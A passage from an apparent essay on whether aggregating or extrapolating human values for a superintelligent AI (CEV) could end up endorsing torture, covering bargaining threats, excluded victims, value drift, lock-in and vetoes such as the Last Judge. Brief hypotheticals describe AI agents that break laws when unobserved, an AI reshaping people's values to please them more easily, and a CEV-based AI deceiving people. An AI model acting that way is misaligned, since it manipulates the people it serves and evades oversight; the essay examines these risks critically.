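| No deal (99% chance of the first, 1% of the second) | −99.01 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | −50 | 10 |

The 99% compare the lesser punishment with no deal, and −50 is better than −99.01. The fanatics also prefer it, since 10 is better than 1. So both sides vote for it, and everyone outside the sect gets a terrible future that 99% of the population hate. A standard formula for bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the same outcome if these are the only ones available. It looks for the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal, which here is

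(−50 + 99.01) × (10 − 1) ≈ 441.

Giving the 99% a one-in-ten chance of the future they want, and otherwise the lesser punishment, would reduce the product to about 433.

The lesser punishment can be of any severity, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed to make him care about them as much as possible. It then subjects each mind to 10^15 years of the worst treatment he can comprehend.

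A policy of ignoring blackmail might defeat Roko's AI, but it wouldn't stop the fanatics, because they would carry out the maximum punishment for its own sake.

The procedure also rewards hatred in milder cases. Cederborg imagined Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra resources. The worse the punishment he wants, the more the others will give him. In another example, Todd campaigns for animals because he opposes all suffering, while Jeff wants people who keep eating meat punished. Jeff would have more influence than a large number of people like Todd, so the most vindictive members of a movement would represent it. The fanatics could even divide their opponents by sparing any heretics who converted and voted to punish the rest.

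Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on Arbital, which a reader quotes in the comments on Cederborg's post. His version of the calculation gives the value of no deal to the majority as

(1 − *p*) − *pL*,

where *p* is the share of people who would create hell for everyone else, and hell is *L* times as bad as heaven is good. If *p* is 1% and *L* is 100, the result is −0.01. The majority would then rather have nothing at all than risk no deal, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not hurting anyone. Yudkowsky added that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

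One commenter replied that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. But under the formula, rarity might not be enough. If one person in a million is a fanatic, the majority's position is still worse than nothing once hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, and a superintelligence might be able to arrange that. The same commenter also suggested that minds designed for happiness might be capable of about as much joy as suffering. This is a better reply, because if hell is only as bad as heaven is good (*L* = 1), fanatics would have to be more than half the population to push the majority below zero. But it depends on what sort of minds exist, and he said he wasn't very confident about it.

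He also guessed that no human would still be fanatical after reflection, reasoning that people who advocate eternal torture are confused. Many believers in hell seem to rely on factual claims that may be false. But Cederborg answered that the flaw doesn't depend on religion. In any population, the procedure gives the most influence to whoever remains most determined to hurt others after reflection. If nobody is like that, the bargaining does no harm, but its designers would be risking everything on that assumption.

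Someone else proposed two constraints. The first would let people have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds. The second would always allow suicide, so that nobody had to stay in an outcome they didn't consent to. Cederborg replied that deleting memories wouldn't satisfy the fanatics, who want all heretics punished and not just the ones they know about. His reply is less convincing against the second constraint. On the definition used here, a being that can always leave is not being tortured, so a reliable right to leave would exclude the worst outcomes. That right would have to cover the created minds as well as the heretics, and nobody could be allowed to punish those who stayed because others had left.

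The most obvious remedy is to change what happens if there is no deal. If the AI would then do nothing, both sides would start from zero, and the 99% would never accept an outcome worth −50 to them. If the rules required everyone's agreement, the fanatics could still block a good future, but they could not threaten anyone with hell. Replacing the imagined random vote with majority rule would also remove this threat. However, Cederborg points out that any majority that voted together, however narrow, could then do anything it wanted to everyone else.

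He preferred to keep the bargaining but limit which wishes count. A wish about Steve would count only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so they can't use it to threaten him. The first test needs careful wording, because an inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain now will save a heretic from hell.

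The rule protects the people the AI consults. If a fanatic wants to create and torture minds to hurt Steve, his wish is about Steve, so it doesn't count. But if a sadist wants to create and torture minds because he enjoys it, his wish may not be about any existing person, so nobody the AI consults can object under this rule. The victims are the same as in Yudkowsky's example of the 80%.

### Victims left out of the count

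The designers of an AI like this have to decide whose wishes it will consult. They can't leave that decision to the AI, because it has to be made before the AI can start. Yudkowsky proposed including all the humans alive at the time. Tomasik asked why the AI should leave out animals, dead people, people who might have been born but weren't, or even beings that want as much suffering as possible. He argued that whoever the designers choose to include, they are already putting in their own values.

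Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings. He compares CEV, which extrapolates only human wishes, with two imaginary alternatives. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, and the other only those of men. After ideal reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but we would still reject the second proposal because women should not have to depend on that. Moret argues that the same objection applies to CEV, because the suffering of animals and digital minds would matter only as far as humans turned out to care about it.

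He thinks their complaint is stronger than the women's would be, because people care less about beings unlike them and have treated animals terribly for the sake of taste. He argues that if men had always treated women as we treat farm animals, making their lives unbearable and killing nearly all of them before adulthood, we would trust men's extrapolated wishes even less.

Moret lists several ways an AI that followed human wishes could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It might spread wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations of history, or create subprograms that can feel to do its work. In these cases the suffering would mostly be a side effect rather than torture. But he also mentions people who would simulate suffering for entertainment or to satisfy sadistic preferences, which would be torture.

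Yudkowsky's alternative was to start with humans and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The argument is that if humans ought to care about chimpanzees, they will once they have thought about it enough. Moret objects to the risk that they won't. Yudkowsky also wanted to include all humans so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the AI's starting point. That reason doesn't apply to chimpanzees or to minds that don't exist yet, because they can't fight over it. His other reason was that he didn't want to be a jerk, which arguably applies to them too.

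Including everyone who can suffer is hard because CEV relies partly on people's wishes to be better, and a hen probably has no such wish. Yudkowsky noticed a similar difficulty with babies. A six-month-old has no aim of becoming an adult, so a literal extrapolation might produce a strange kind of super-infant.

One of Tomasik's readers objected to including chickens because a chicken couldn't learn or follow human ethics. Another replied that it wouldn't need to for its interests to count. That seems right, but it changes the proposal, since the designers would be deciding what is good for the chicken instead of discovering what it values. This change hardly matters for torture, because we can know that a chicken doesn't want to be in agony without extrapolating its values.

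Differences in population size are a worse problem. In the same discussion, Tomasik compared ten billion humans with 10^18 insects, or a hundred million insects for each person. If insects are sentient and all sentient beings have equal votes, human wishes would hardly count. If insects have smaller votes, somebody has to choose how much smaller, and a tiny vote would protect a victim little more than no vote at all.

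Digital minds add to these difficulties because they can be copied. If only minds that exist at the start get votes, the AI will not consult victims created later. If new minds also get votes, anyone with enough computers can create billions of minds designed to approve of torture. The AI's designers also need a test for which programs are conscious. Mestroyer warned that if the AI's idea of a person is narrower than yours, it could destroy vast numbers of beings you consider people. The same mistake would let someone torture those beings without their objections being counted.

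Moret says there are very strong reasons to include all sentient beings if we can, but that other reasons could outweigh them. He says it isn't clear which proposal would be best to attempt.

Much of the difficulty comes from treating protection from torture and a vote on the whole future as the same thing. A hen's resistance to its own torture can count in full even if the hen has no say in what happens to distant galaxies. Designers could extend Cederborg's rule to every being that can suffer, whenever it comes into existence, and ignore all wishes to torture it, without giving it any other influence. They would still need a test for consciousness, but they would not have to extrapolate what insects would want or worry about beings created to sway the vote. They would also have to write the rule in before the first vote, which Yudkowsky refused to do. If 80% of people really didn't care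 about the victims, that majority would have no reason to add the rule afterwards.

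## Moral change that does not come from reflection

The share of people who care about the victims of torture could change before anyone builds an AI that acts on people's wishes, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with argument. Values can spread because their holders grow rich or have many children, because holding them wins admiration, because somebody rewrites minds, or because a ruler stops everyone from changing back. Any of these can produce value drift, which is change that the people who held the earlier values would not endorse as an improvement. Victims would suffer just as much whether a society came to approve of torture through drift or through reasoning.

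### Competition between values

Even a slight advantage in growth, if it lasts, can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 1% of a population doesn't mind causing suffering, that this lets them grow 1% a year faster than everyone else, and that children keep their parents' values. This group will be half the population after about 460 years, and 99% of it after about 920.

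Among machines this could happen much faster, because AIs could produce new generations in minutes (Hendrycks, 2023). In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will have to use whichever AI agents get the best results. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally do better than one that never breaks it, because it has more options. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and care little about humans.

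But selfish agents aren't necessarily cruel. Torture uses energy and computing power that could go towards growth, so competition favours it only where it gives an advantage. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on which groups might do the most harm in the far future, suggests that some regimes could profit by exploiting digital minds in ways that make them suffer extremely. A society that depended on such minds would have a strong motive to decide that their suffering didn't matter.

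But an owner might do better with workers who liked their work. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that people could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. They think this might still be bad, but it would not be torture.

Competition also favours patience. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they may eventually own most wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer the hope that these people will mostly be altruists by noting that someone can be extremely patient and totally misguided. A patient group that wanted to torture its enemies would be at no disadvantage while it was still saving. It would use resources on torture only when it started to spend, and by then it might have no serious rivals.

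Hendrycks recommends resisting these pressures by designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what AIs can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. If competitors rarely gain from torture, they should give up less by accepting a ban on it than by accepting most other rules.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hendrycks fears strong competition, whereas Robin Hanson fears that competition between cultures has become too weak. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out the reasoning from a talk he gave in 2024. Competition between species does more to keep life well adapted than competition within them, and he thinks the same is true of cultures. There used to be many cultures, and war and famine destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Over the last couple of centuries, most have merged into a few large ones, which rarely face such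 threats. Their values still change, but the values that spread within a culture may not help it survive. Hanson's usual example is the fall in birth rates.

Hanson was still developing the argument in October 2026, when he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation besides "mass death and fragmentation". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he now sees his own culture as broken and can't stay loyal to its key norms.

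If most recent moral change is drift, the modern dislike of cruelty may be a fashion that spread because nothing happened to stop it, and fashions can reverse. However, in the changes that Strimling's team studied, American opinion moved towards the side with better arguments about harm and fairness. Hanson could accept this, since drift can have a definite direction. He complains that a persuasive argument may still lead a culture to adopt customs that do it no good.

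More importantly, a custom can help a culture survive without being good. A society that tortured dissenters might be stable and have plenty of children. Medieval Europe had much more of the competition that Hanson thinks we lack, and its courts used the rack. So even if he is right about drift, stronger selection between cultures would not protect anyone from torture.

### Morality as a way to win approval

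Wei Dai, a programmer who often writes on LessWrong, argued in the 2021 post *Morality is Scary* that most people take up whatever morality earns them respect in their group, instead of treating morality as something to work out. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the vast majority "do not care about trying to figure out normativity via careful philosophical reasoning" and are playing status games instead.

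A status game can be about almost anything. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people reliably pursue prestige by the standards of their local culture. *New Cause Area*, which proposes steering status games towards better ends, adds that these games did not develop out of any concern for morality.

Outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, received a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely.

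Competition for approval can also push a group towards extremes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes movements whose members try to outdo each other in loyalty by adopting harsher views and punishing the slightest dissent. Suppose a group admires severity, and its members demand sentences 5% longer each year. After a century, a ten-year sentence would have grown to more than 1,300 years. If courts could run copied minds at high speed, a prisoner would serve the full sentence.

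The same process could make a group ever more merciful. In most rich countries today, someone who boasted of torturing a cat would lose nearly all his friends. So Dai's view gives a reason to expect conformity, but we can't use it to predict what people will conform to. It is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour can be explained afterwards as a bid for status. A cruel status game is easiest to stop where people can safely leave the group or criticise it.

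Dai discusses an "interim morality" in which people would put off the question of what is good and concentrate on keeping the ability to do the best thing later, once they understand better what that is. He thinks this idea has little support because most people aren't trying to find out what is good.

### Editing minds

Parents, teachers and governments already shape people's values, but slowly and unreliably. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that future people will be able to change their own natures dramatically. Some might stay human, while others might upload their minds and modify themselves into many different forms.

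Someone who hates cruelty has a strong reason to refuse an edit that would make her enjoy it, just as she would have a strong reason to refuse the pill in Arbital's example, which makes murder seem right. So if everyone chose only their own edits, editing would probably remove more sadism than it created.

A series of small edits could weaken this protection. Imagine a prison guard who finds his work upsetting and has his sympathy for prisoners reduced by 10%. He now minds slightly less about losing another 10%. After twenty such edits he has about 12% of his original sympathy left, a result that would have appalled him if offered on the first day.

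The greater danger is that people will edit each other. A ruler who could rewrite his subjects could make them approve of torture without persuading or frightening them. Even a well-meaning AI might change people's values if its goal were to satisfy whatever values people had. It would eventually notice that its actions affect what people want, and that making people content with what they have can be easier than giving them something better. It could do this without changing its own goal, just as someone who wants to wear the latest fashion can replace all his clothes and still want the same thing.

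It's hard to see why an AI like that would steer people towards torture, since torture victims are about as dissatisfied as anyone can be. The AI would have a reason to only if it didn't count the victims' wishes and if approving of the torture made everyone else easier to please.

Designers could not solve the problem by telling the AI to leave human values alone. Chess programs have already changed how people feel about chess, and a superintelligence would change how they feel about far more than that. Designers could instead tell the AI to use the values people held just before it existed. Those values are clear enough about torturing children, but few people in the 2020s have settled views on what we owe to a copied mind.

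### Rulers who cannot be removed

Competition, fashion and editing can all reverse the moral changes they cause. Such reversals would be impossible under lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent because those who hold it can prevent change.

Death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest has never brought down the most totalitarian regimes, and that advanced AI could make revolt even harder. A dictator who stopped ageing or became an upload might never die. If defending territory also became much easier than attacking it, nobody could invade.

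Stephen Clare, in an article on stable totalitarianism, put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, thinks it is considerably more likely that such a regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's future, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. Both could be right, because a regime can last forever without ruling everyone. A cruel regime with 1% of the reachable universe could still torture far more beings than have ever lived on Earth.

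The essay on fanaticism argues that ideological fanatics are the worst candidates for lock-in. It defines them as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. That count depends on debatable judgments about how to group events, and it measures deaths rather than suffering.

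Not all fanatics are malevolent, the essay's term for people with strong narcissistic, Machiavellian, psychopathic or sadistic traits. Many sincerely believe they are doing right and will die for their cause. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but not a fanatic, while Hitler and Stalin were both. According to the essay, fanatics and malevolent people often want others to suffer as an end in itself, and may still want it after careful thought. An AI that faithfully obeyed such a person could be more dangerous than one that ignored human wishes.

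The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal torture. It counted respondents who gave all of these answers:

- If there is no hell, humans ought to build one where the wicked suffer terribly and without end.
- Evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever".
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

The share of respondents who gave all three answers was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Even 1% of humanity is more than eighty million people.

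These figures are rough. If the respondents were spread evenly over the six countries, there were about 180 in each, and a result of 12% could easily be off by five points. Choosing "forever" on a questionnaire is also easy, although requiring three matching answers should have excluded some careless responses. Religion can't be the whole explanation, since China was in the higher group and Pakistan in the lower one. The survey is evidence against the idea that hardly anyone wants eternal torture. It doesn't show that anyone's wish would survive reflection, but a ruler could act on such a wish without reflecting.

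The essay nevertheless argues that fanatics will probably lose. The three states it classes as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also tend to hate one another and to reject inconvenient facts, as when the Nazis dismissed relativity as "Jewish physics". However, they are good at seizing power violently, because they will do things that others won't.

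A reader of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, another copy of the essay, objected that confident mainstream worldviews can be dangerous too. The reader cited the killing of at least 500,000 people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged. The objection has some merit in the case of torture, since a government could build a hell for criminals because ordinary voters wanted one.

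### Whether a society would find what is good and pursue it

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines the hope that a free and well-informed society would discover what is good and aim for it despite these pressures. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to being as good as possible, and ask how people might reach one.

People could reach the best future directly if most of those with power came to agree about what is good, were right, and wanted to act on that view. They would have to want whatever is best, not only a particular cause they think is best. They would also have to avoid other obstacles, such as extinction, an early lock-in, or false beliefs that spread too well to correct.

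Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's moral views are unlikely to converge, whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it would probably strike most people as very strange, and they might ignore it or choose not to learn it. If there isn't, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. People's agreement today offers little reassurance, because small differences between their views may become very large as those views develop.

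They have more hope for trade. Even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, found the right view and cared about it, that minority could bargain with everyone else. One group might take our galaxy and another the distant ones, and both could get nearly everything they wanted.

Trade would do less good if only a few people held power, because the right moral view might not be represented among them. Threats could also ruin the benefits of trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over his resources. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good in the future. Torture could then be common even though nobody valued it for its own sake.

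Moorhouse and MacAskill don't put a probability on moral agreement, but MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier figure of less than 1%. The 5–10% is not the chance of avoiding torture, since a future with a twentieth of the possible value could still be far better than the present and contain no torture.

### Why torture might stay rare

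If the best future is a narrow target, so is a future full of torture, because people who want more art, knowledge or galaxies don't need victims. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* observes that an alien species could consistently value torturing as many children as possible, but consistency doesn't make such values likely, just as it doesn't make the Babyeaters' values likely.

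Most people also object strongly to gross mistreatment. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant expects a lot of agreement about whether enslaving people is bad, and less about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. He points out that people who disagree about matters of taste can live differently. Trade could also help victims. If treating digital minds well were cheap, a minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it.

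Abundance should remove many of the usual motives for cruelty. Nobody needs to torture a man to find his hidden grain if everyone has plenty. But wealth also lets people pursue wishes that they couldn't afford before. Suppose someone gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on himself, and one unit from every million dollars he spends on a cause. He does best to spend on himself until

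1/*c* = 1/1,000,000,

which is at a million dollars, and to give the rest to the cause. With a billion dollars, he would give it 99.9%. That is good news if the cause is curing disease, but the sum is the same if it is punishing heretics.

Real billionaires are less devoted to causes than this. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth could plausibly earn. Billionaires may keep finding new ways to spend money on themselves, including to outdo each other. Althaus agrees that status games could become more common as scarcity decreases. He adds that people who no longer need to argue about jobs and prices may argue more about their ultimate values, on which fanatics are least willing to compromise.

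None of these processes makes torture likely in general. Competition mostly favours indifference, while status games and voluntary editing tend to strengthen the values people already have. Lock-in worries me most, because it could give a small cruel group lasting power over people who hate what it does.

How likely torture is also depends on how many societies there are. Suppose a hundred civilisations settle different parts of the galaxy, and each has a 1% chance of coming to endorse torture permanently. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

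1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The chance would be lower if they shared laws against torture and could enforce them, but higher if they had agreed never to interfere with each other.

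## Whether present values should limit what a later society may do

People who don't want any future civilisation to torture could try to forbid it now, before anyone has the power to lock in the opposite view. That would mean overruling their successors. This is easy to defend if the successors are obeying a dictator or their values have drifted, but much harder if they hold views that the people forbidding torture would reach themselves after learning more and thinking better.

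Suppose a forecast that we have every reason to trust says that humanity's extrapolated values endorse torture.

### Accepting the result or blaming the method

If a later society endorsed torture, one response would be to accept that we were wrong to condemn it. People have often been wrong about morality without suspecting it. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record is bad enough that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If our horror of torture were only a leftover from evolution, like some of the values they discuss, we might have to give it up.

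The other response is to conclude that the extrapolation went wrong. A trustworthy forecast of what a procedure would produce doesn't show that the procedure was a good one. Somebody had to decide what counts as thinking better or becoming a better person, and a mistake in that decision would affect the result. In an example from Arbital, an algorithm reports that people have no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a machine that makes paperclips. The algorithm's programmers should suspect that they chose a silly way of working out what people want.

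Which response is reasonable depends on how reliable the method is and how unlikely the result seemed beforehand. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that sound reflection endorses torture and a 10% chance that our method is faulty, and that a faulty method would endorse torture one time in five. If the method then endorses torture, the chance that it is sound is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

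We should probably conclude that the method is faulty, but we should be much less sure about torture than we were. If the chance of a faulty method were only 1%, the result would have an 83% chance of being correct, and we should probably accept it. Someone who had put the chance that sound reflection endorses torture at one in a million would conclude that the method is faulty in both cases. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, because nobody has extrapolated anyone's values and checked the answer.

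We would have good reason to accept the result if it came from a fact we had missed and differently designed extrapolations agreed. We would have good reason to reject it if it disappeared when the designers slightly changed their definition of a better person, or if they had left the victims out of the extrapolation.

### A theorem that nobody expected

Mathematicians sometimes have to accept results that seem absurd. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that a solid ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Other mathematicians could check every line of the proof and see why the result is less absurd than it sounds. Some of the pieces are so irregular that they have no defined volume, so the rule that volumes add up doesn't apply to them.

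The proof relies on the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite collections. Most mathematicians accept both the axiom and the result, but someone who finds the result unbelievable can reject the axiom. So people can still reject the premises of a flawless proof, though they can see which ones they would have to reject.

*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AIs have a decent chance of agreeing about them, but how either would discover them is still an open question. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that even if moral realism is true, it provides no method for getting from data about human behaviour to correct values. Without an agreed method, we can't check a moral conclusion the way we check a proof.

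Moral arguments do have steps, but each step is less certain than a line of a proof. If an argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that long arguments also deserve distrust because they leave plenty of room for self-serving reasoning. People sometimes invent new kinds of valid argument and sometimes new ways to rationalise. In both cases, an outsider who can't assess the argument sees only that some people accept it and others don't.

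If a superintelligence offered to explain why torture is right, we would have good reason to be wary. It could probably persuade us whether or not it was correct, so our being persuaded would be little evidence that it was right. But refusing to listen would also be risky, because we would reject a sound argument as readily as a bad one.

Yudkowsky guessed that CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. That may be good advice about most questions, but if CEV endorsed torture, the public would have its conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

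### The Last Judge

As a precaution, Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers see what CEV would do before they let it act, but he asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Americans in 1800 would have found much of 2000 horrifying, and we might likewise reject a good future if we saw it in advance.

His compromise was a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. The Judge could not ask for the same future without the torture. This restriction is meant to keep the Judge from becoming a ruler. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A yes or no carries one bit of information. He would allow the programmers three attempts, which give them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen outcomes would give them four bits, and he thought anyone who needed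 that many attempts was incompetent.

He was unsure whether a Judge would be necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do, and he expected a mature theory of safe AI to show what checks this required. He recognized that the job could be hard. For example, if a future society let babies grow into super-infants instead of ordinary humans, the Judge would see the parents weeping, read the philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI.

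Torture should be an easier case, provided the Judge noticed it. A billion tortured minds might fit in an ordinary-looking building, so the Judge would need to know what was happening inside the computers as well as what the cities looked like.

Yudkowsky's reluctance to interfere came partly from a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda terrorists were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He asked what advice he would give them, and resolved to follow it himself. He would not want them to check that humanity ended up Muslim, because they might switch the AI off on discovering that everyone would become an atheist. If he wrote his own convictions into the AI, he would have to let them do the same.

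This argument is strong against most fixed limits but weaker against a ban on torture. An atheist and a religious fanatic can't each accept the other's religious test, but both have reason to want a rule that the other side's AI must not torture anyone. They might still disagree about whether the rule should cover the damned.

### A bill of rights written by someone else

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights for CEV because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He also foresaw that people would later blame him for every right he had left to a majority vote, saying it should never have depended on one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he applied the same principle to everything else that programmers happen to think is a good idea, including libertarianism, socialism and making people happy.

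Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever replaced CEV, to rule out what he called "deadly darknesses". It might bind every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. Its writers might rather see humanity destroy itself than let such things happen. So he could accept one generation binding all later ones, as long as extrapolated humanity made the decision and not a few programmers. But if people's extrapolated values endorsed torture, they would probably not vote to ban it, so the bill of rights would give no protection.

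He thought it silly, and even harmful, to argue against your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing objections to a good answer. But he also wrote that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards it. He might disagree with it because he had missed something, because his own extrapolated views differed from humanity's, or because the extrapolation had gone wrong.

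He added that he would decline to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted them, and he thought it proper for CEV to decline too, but he didn't explain how it could. If CEV is guided only by what extrapolated people want, it can refuse a wish only when they also want it to refuse. A refusal that didn't depend on their wishes would be a fixed limit of the kind he had declined to write.

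Arbital's account ties the meaning of "right" to your own extrapolated volition. If humanity's combined volition endorsed torture and yours did not, you could say that humanity's was wrong to endorse it. If yours endorsed it too, you could object only by rejecting that account or the way someone had extrapolated your volition.

### Two ways for a veto to fail

Letting a present society veto a later one also protects any terrible practice the present society already has. If Americans of 1800 had been able to veto the America of 2000, they might have done so because interracial marriage appalled them, and so prevented the end of slavery. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers can say no at any point before the AI starts and leave humanity no worse off than before. For the nearly 900,000 people enslaved in the United States in 1800, being no worse off would have meant staying enslaved.

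On the other hand, Yudkowsky told Rovner that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things if it failed to find what is good in people, and that the Last Judge would have to approve the outcome first. Without the Judge's veto, nothing would stop a permissive majority like the one in his 80/20 example.

A Judge can also make bad designs look safe. Suppose the Judge approves every good outcome and catches 90% of bad ones. If half of all designs are good, only about 9% of those the Judge approves will be bad. But if the programmers are so confused that just 1% of their designs are good, the share of approved designs that are bad is

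(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%.

Repeated failures suggest that the programmers are in the second situation. Arbital therefore warns against taking a dozen tries to define CEV, because the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws the programmers couldn't see.

A narrower veto would avoid some of the problems raised by the 1800 example. A Judge from 1800 told only to reject legal torture would have had no reason to object to abolition or interracial marriage, but good reason to object to his own society, where owners could legally flog the people they enslaved. The example is therefore a strong objection to letting people veto whatever shocks them about a later society, but a much weaker objection to letting them veto torture.

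### Limits that no wish may override

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and widely shared preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI should be as competent as possible within those limits, and people can adapt it to their own values as long as it stays within them.

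An AI can treat honesty as a constraint or as one goal to weigh against others. Patients sometimes follow a treatment better if someone exaggerates its benefits, so an AI that weighed honesty against their health would learn to lie to them, whereas one with honesty as a constraint would not consider lying. Kazeev and Phan apply this distinction to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If a CEV-based AI concluded that idealised humanity approves of some well-meant deception, it would deceive people, but an AI with the honesty constraint they propose would still refuse. A ban on torture could work in the same way, because an AI can always comply by declining to act.

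However, their reasons for choosing this floor do not support such a ban. They argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, and that each has a benchmark other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality. They say values such as gender roles have no such benchmark, and the wrongness of torture seems to lack one too. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everyone, so a torture law that a state published and applied evenly could meet that standard. They would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs, but those limits are not part of the floor.

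Under this proposal, developers would also publish each version of the floor and let people challenge it, so later generations may be able to revise it even though the AI and its users must follow it.

Leibo and colleagues object to CEV because they think it treats moral disagreement as a result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They think some disagreements are fundamental, and that societies survive them with the help of courts, legislatures and shared norms. They would rather ask how people can live together than search for a hidden goal that everyone shares.

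Leibo and colleagues' criticism of CEV is only partly fair. Yudkowsky thought a single unifying moral theory unlikely, and wanted CEV to leave people's options open where their wishes don't converge. Leibo and colleagues also say that the fundamentalists and the atheist in his thought experiment find they share one extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's version they agree on a procedure, which the fundamentalists still expect to lead everyone to Islam. But the criticism does apply to anyone who assumes that all approval of torture is a misunderstanding.

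Institutions for resolving conflict would not guarantee a ban on torture either. People can keep the peace among everyone who could disrupt it while torturing those who couldn't. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that what is appropriate is not always morally good.

An observation by the philosopher Michael Walzer makes it harder to choose fixed limits. People feel violations of rules peculiar to their own culture as strongly as violations of rules that other cultures share, and they can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. So the strength of our horror at torture doesn't show that it's safe to make a ban permanent.

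*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, offers a more useful test. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but says rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the decision. Torture arguably meets all three conditions. Claude is also meant to keep to certain hard constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. But this advice is for current AI models, whose values may be flawed, and Anthropic expects to revise it, so it supports a ban on torture for now more clearly than a permanent one that would bind wiser minds.

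### Whether torture is the right thing to fix

A ban on torture has some advantages over other candidates for a permanent rule. People who opposed interracial marriage in 1800 relied on false beliefs about race, whereas the case against torture relies on the beliefs that the victims suffer terribly and can't get away. When those beliefs are true, more knowledge won't correct them. A rule in favour of private property would be riskier, because later people might all prefer to live without private property.

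Agreement that torture is wrong is weaker than one might expect, though, since over a third of people in the 2016 Red Cross survey accepted torture to obtain military information. A ban on torturing people for fun would have far more support, but it would not cover torture for interrogation, punishment or the greater good. A total ban would protect more victims, but those who imposed it would overrule many people alive today as well as their descendants.

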